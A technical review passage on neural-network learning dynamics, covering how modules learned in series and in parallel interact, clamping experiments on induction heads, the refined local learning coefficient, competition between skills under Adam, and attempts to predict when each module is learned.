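For a mode in a deep linear network, each module's strength scales the other's gradient. When the first module's strength, a, is near zero and the second's, b, is 0.01, the first module learns 100 times more slowly than it would if the second had finished learning.

Orthogonal outputs do not remove this dependence. Suppose the first module outputs z = ax, the second outputs bz², and the target is x². If x is distributed symmetrically around zero, the two outputs are uncorrelated. With x scaled so that E[x⁴] = 1, gradient flow still gives

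da/dt = 2ab(1 − a²b)

db/dt = a²(1 − a²b)

Modules in series are close to independent only if one has finished learning or changes much more slowly than the other. In the first pair of equations, the equation for a is linear when b is fixed, so a approaches its target smoothly, without a plateau. One could test for this effect by supplying one part of a mechanism in its finished form from the start of training and checking whether a sudden drop in the loss becomes a smooth decline.

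### The parts of an induction head

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in language models at about the same time as the loss suddenly drops. Researchers often attributed the suddenness to the interaction between two heads in different layers. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by intervening during training.

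They trained small transformers with two layers of attention heads on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two characters with their labels, followed by a third character from the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could not memorise them and had to find the matching character and copy its label. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, as if the network were guessing between the two labels shown, and then rose quickly to 99.99%.

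Singh and colleagues divided the mechanism into three parts. The first layer attends to the previous position and copies its content forward, the induction head finds the match, and the same head copies the label to the output. They then "clamped" some parts, replacing their activations with those of a finished version throughout training. These experiments used one induction head.

| Parts supplied from the start | Parts left to learn | Loss during training |
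|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The pattern matches the equations for modules in series. When only one part remains to be learned, the loss falls smoothly, but when two or more parts must develop together, it plateaus and then drops. Singh and colleagues obtained the same pattern from a toy loss that depends on the product of three learned vectors.

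The parts still had some separate influence on the timing. Adding character classes slowed only matching, and adding labels slowed only copying. Either change delayed the drop in the full network. Studying the parts separately can therefore explain why these changes delay the drop, but Singh and colleagues did not calculate when it would occur. Each part learned much faster alone than the whole mechanism did.

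Singh and colleagues also tested heads that work side by side. The full network had eight heads in its second layer, and all of them came to behave to some extent like induction heads. Each could learn the task when it was the only one of the eight active during training, though more slowly than the full network. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge in the full network. But the second to emerge had been the third slowest alone, so the isolated runs did not predict the rest of the order. Singh and colleagues suggest that the first head may have helped the second. The equations for modules side by side would also predict interference between these heads, because heads that do the same job overlap heavily.

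### How attention heads become different

The local learning coefficient makes it possible to follow heads through training without intervening. It measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss near its current value. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within t of the current loss. The coefficient is

λ = −lim log₂[V(t/2)/V(t)] as t → 0

Suppose the loss is lowest when a single weight w is zero and rises as w². Then V(t) is proportional to √t, so halving t multiplies the volume by about 0.71, and λ is ½. If the loss rises as w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ is ¼. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. A higher λ therefore indicates a more complex solution.

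Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) introduced two refinements of the local learning coefficient in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. The weight-refined version varies the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined version measures the loss on a chosen kind of data instead of the training data. Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient by making small random changes to the weights, guided by the gradient, and measuring the average rise in the loss.

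They applied both versions to a two-layer attention-only transformer trained on ordinary text. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. A clustering algorithm given only these curves recovered the types of head that Wang and colleagues had identified from behaviour. These included induction heads, heads that attend to the previous token, and "multigram" heads, which help predict common sequences of tokens. The two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients at the end of training, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Switching that head off mainly harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters.

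The heads therefore became specialised, but this does not mean they learned independently. The weight-refined coefficient of one head depends on the current state of all the others, which the measurement holds fixed. One result even suggests that the heads' learning was linked. Wang and colleagues measured the heads on text generated by a one-layer transformer. Such text contains only patterns that a network can learn without cooperation between layers. As heads that attend to the previous token developed, the coefficient on this text began to fall in the first layer's multigram heads and rise in the second layer's heads. Wang and colleagues interpret such changes as heads losing simple patterns when the layers begin to work together.

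The estimates are uncertain because the method assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, which is unlikely during training, and because the true coefficient of a transformer is unknown. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

### Abilities that need several components

A combined ability can appear suddenly even if its components are learned independently. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of diffusion models on a synthetic task, illustrates this with a simple formula. Suppose a model has probability p of learning each of n basic abilities at any step, never forgets them, and can combine them as soon as it has them all. The probability that it has the combined ability by step t is

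P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, a single ability reaches a probability of 50% at step 69. An ability that needs four components is at only 6% then and reaches 50% at step 183. A late, steep rise is therefore not evidence that the components affected one another's learning. Clamping provides better evidence because it changes what the remaining parts have to learn.

Language models usually learn the components of a composite task first. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. One composite task was to turn a verb into its "-ing" form and write it in capitals. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy threshold on each task. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it emerged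 before one component, and in three cases before both.

If a model learns a composite task after its components, that is only weak evidence that learning the composite task depends on learning the components. If a model performs each of two steps correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete both steps only 64% of the time. Accuracy on the composite task will therefore reach 80% later than accuracy on either step, even if the model learned the two steps separately.

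The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs. Liu and colleagues could also predict the learning curve of a held-out composite task from the curves of tasks that the model represented similarly. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose in every model, by about 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, so the curves of the simple tasks did not contain all the information needed to predict the composite ones.

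A controlled experiment in *Physics of Skill Learning* provides stronger evidence of dependence. The small network learned the parity of four bits only after learning the parities of both pairs, but this could simply be because the larger parity is harder to learn. The experiment therefore replaced the third task with the parity of four other bits. The network learned this task much later than the original one, so it must have used the first two tasks to learn the original.

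How much one component depends on another also varies with how the task combines them. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks that each combined a private parity with one shared by all the tasks. They combined the parities with NAND, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1, so if either parity is 0, the output is 1. Each parity is 0 half the time, so learning one reduces the average uncertainty about the output from about 0.81 bits to 0.5. In the example they report, the loss plateaued near 0.5 after the network learned the private parity and fell again when it learned the shared one. If the tasks had instead combined the two parities into a larger parity, learning only one would not have reduced this uncertainty at all.

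### Competition between unrelated skills

Skills with no overlap can still affect one another if training does not use plain gradient descent. *Physics of Skill Learning* represents each skill by a direction tᵢ in weight space. The skill's level is sᵢ = (θ − θ₀)·tᵢ, and the loss is the sum of pᵢ(1 − sᵢ)², where pᵢ is the skill's frequency. If the directions are orthogonal, plain gradient descent learns each skill separately, in a time proportional to 1/pᵢ.

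Sign gradient descent (SignGD) uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. A common skill with a large gradient determines nearly all the signs, so a rare skill makes little progress until the common one is almost learned. The popular optimiser Adam behaves like something between SignGD and ordinary gradient descent. In one experiment, a two-layer network trained with Adam learned two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, but rapid progress on it began only after the network had learned the common one.

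A simpler model treats this as competition for a limited resource. If uᵢ = 1 − sᵢ is the unlearned part of skill i, then

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ + N₀)

where η sets the overall speed and N₀ represents wasted steps. If N₀ is zero, the rates for all the skills always add up to η, so faster progress on one skill means slower progress on the others. With two skills, one 100 times as common as the other, the rarer takes about 1.9 times as long to become 99% learned. Under gradient descent it would take 100 times as long.

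When the skills overlap, the model replaces pᵢuᵢ in the numerator with a sum of terms (tᵢ·tₖ)pₖuₖ. For two equally common skills, this sum is proportional to (1 − a₁) + c(1 − a₂), the drive derived earlier. When there are more skills than dimensions, some skills must overlap, and in simulations of this case some skills became worse than at the start.

A deeper network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons learned to output the squares of two numbers, x and y, where y was zero in 99% of examples. In almost all of 100 runs with Adam, y² took at least twice as long to learn as x². When the researchers built in modules by splitting the network into two unconnected halves, the halves learned in about the same time in most runs. The tasks had separate inputs and outputs, so the delay in the ordinary network must have come from sharing weights during training.

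### Predicting a deep network from its modules

The most direct way to test whether the two-layer theory can be applied to each module would be to predict when modules will be learned before training the network. Researchers would take a nonlinear network with three or more layers, identify its modules without using the run they want to predict, and calculate when each module should be learned if the others were absent or already learned. They would then train the network from many random starts and compare the predicted order and timing with the results. The predictions would also need to beat a simple rule such as "common skills come first", which already does fairly well in simple cases. When Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty, the rank correlation between how common a task was and when it was learned was −0.80.

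Existing work falls short of this test. Marchetti and colleagues prove the order of learning for two-layer networks but construct their deeper networks by hand. Liu, Zheng and Qu, in *Physics of Feature Learning 1*, trained a network with two hidden layers on a sum of ten functions, one for each input variable. They counted the neurons in the second hidden layer that were active for some inputs and inactive for others. The number fell sharply in the first 50 steps, stayed at about 14 during a plateau, rose between steps 500 and 1,500, then levelled off. This target would suit separate predictions for each module, but they offered only hypotheses after seeing the results.

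Rawal and DeWeese can predict when a deep nonlinear network leaves its first plateau, but their formula combines all the features, and calculating the time for one feature at a time can give the wrong answer. The escape time is proportional to 1/Γ, where Γ is the length of the vector E[yx]. If two features each contribute a vector of length 1 and the vectors are perpendicular, Γ is about 1.41, so the network escapes about 29% sooner than with either feature alone. If they point in opposite directions, they cancel and the theory no longer applies.

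The closest attempt is Rydel's *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026). Rydel trained linear networks on artificial worlds to place entities at points in space and represent each relation between them as a displacement. Each world had 16 laws of the form r_z = r_x + r_y, meaning that following relation x and then relation y always has the same effect as following relation z. The network had to discover these laws from examples, and some laws had more evidence than others. Rydel counted a law as learned when the network answered every withheld question about it correctly and the positions it gave entities were accurate enough, both for ten consecutive checks.

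The network stored its positions and displacements either in a single matrix or as the product of two or three matrices. Rydel predicted when it would learn each law and compared the predictions with training in 200 worlds for each depth.

| Matrices | Median learning times of the 16 laws, in epochs | Predictions within 25 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 to 21,438 | 100.0% |
| 2 | 1,025 to 2,062 | 99.9% |
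| 3 | 1,125 to 1,400 | 98.8% |

With one matrix, the errors split into modes that each shrink at their own rate, so one can predict each mode separately and add the results. With two or three matrices, the modes affect one another, so Rydel had to solve the equations for all the weights together, starting from the network's own initial weights. The predictions for these deeper networks are accurate, but they come from calculating the whole network rather than from a theory of its parts. The times for different laws also become more similar with depth. With three matrices, guessing about 1,260 epochs for every law would come within about 12% of each median.

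Another of Rydel's experiments shows how new learning can disrupt earlier learning. The network first learned two separate groups of entities and then received one fact linking them. With three matrices, the average number of correct comparisons between the groups rose from 0.4 to 80 out of 80. But in 136 of the 200 worlds, the network temporarily got at least one of 24 previously learned facts wrong. A prediction that treated the two groups as finished modules would have missed these errors. Rydel leaves nonlinear networks to future work.
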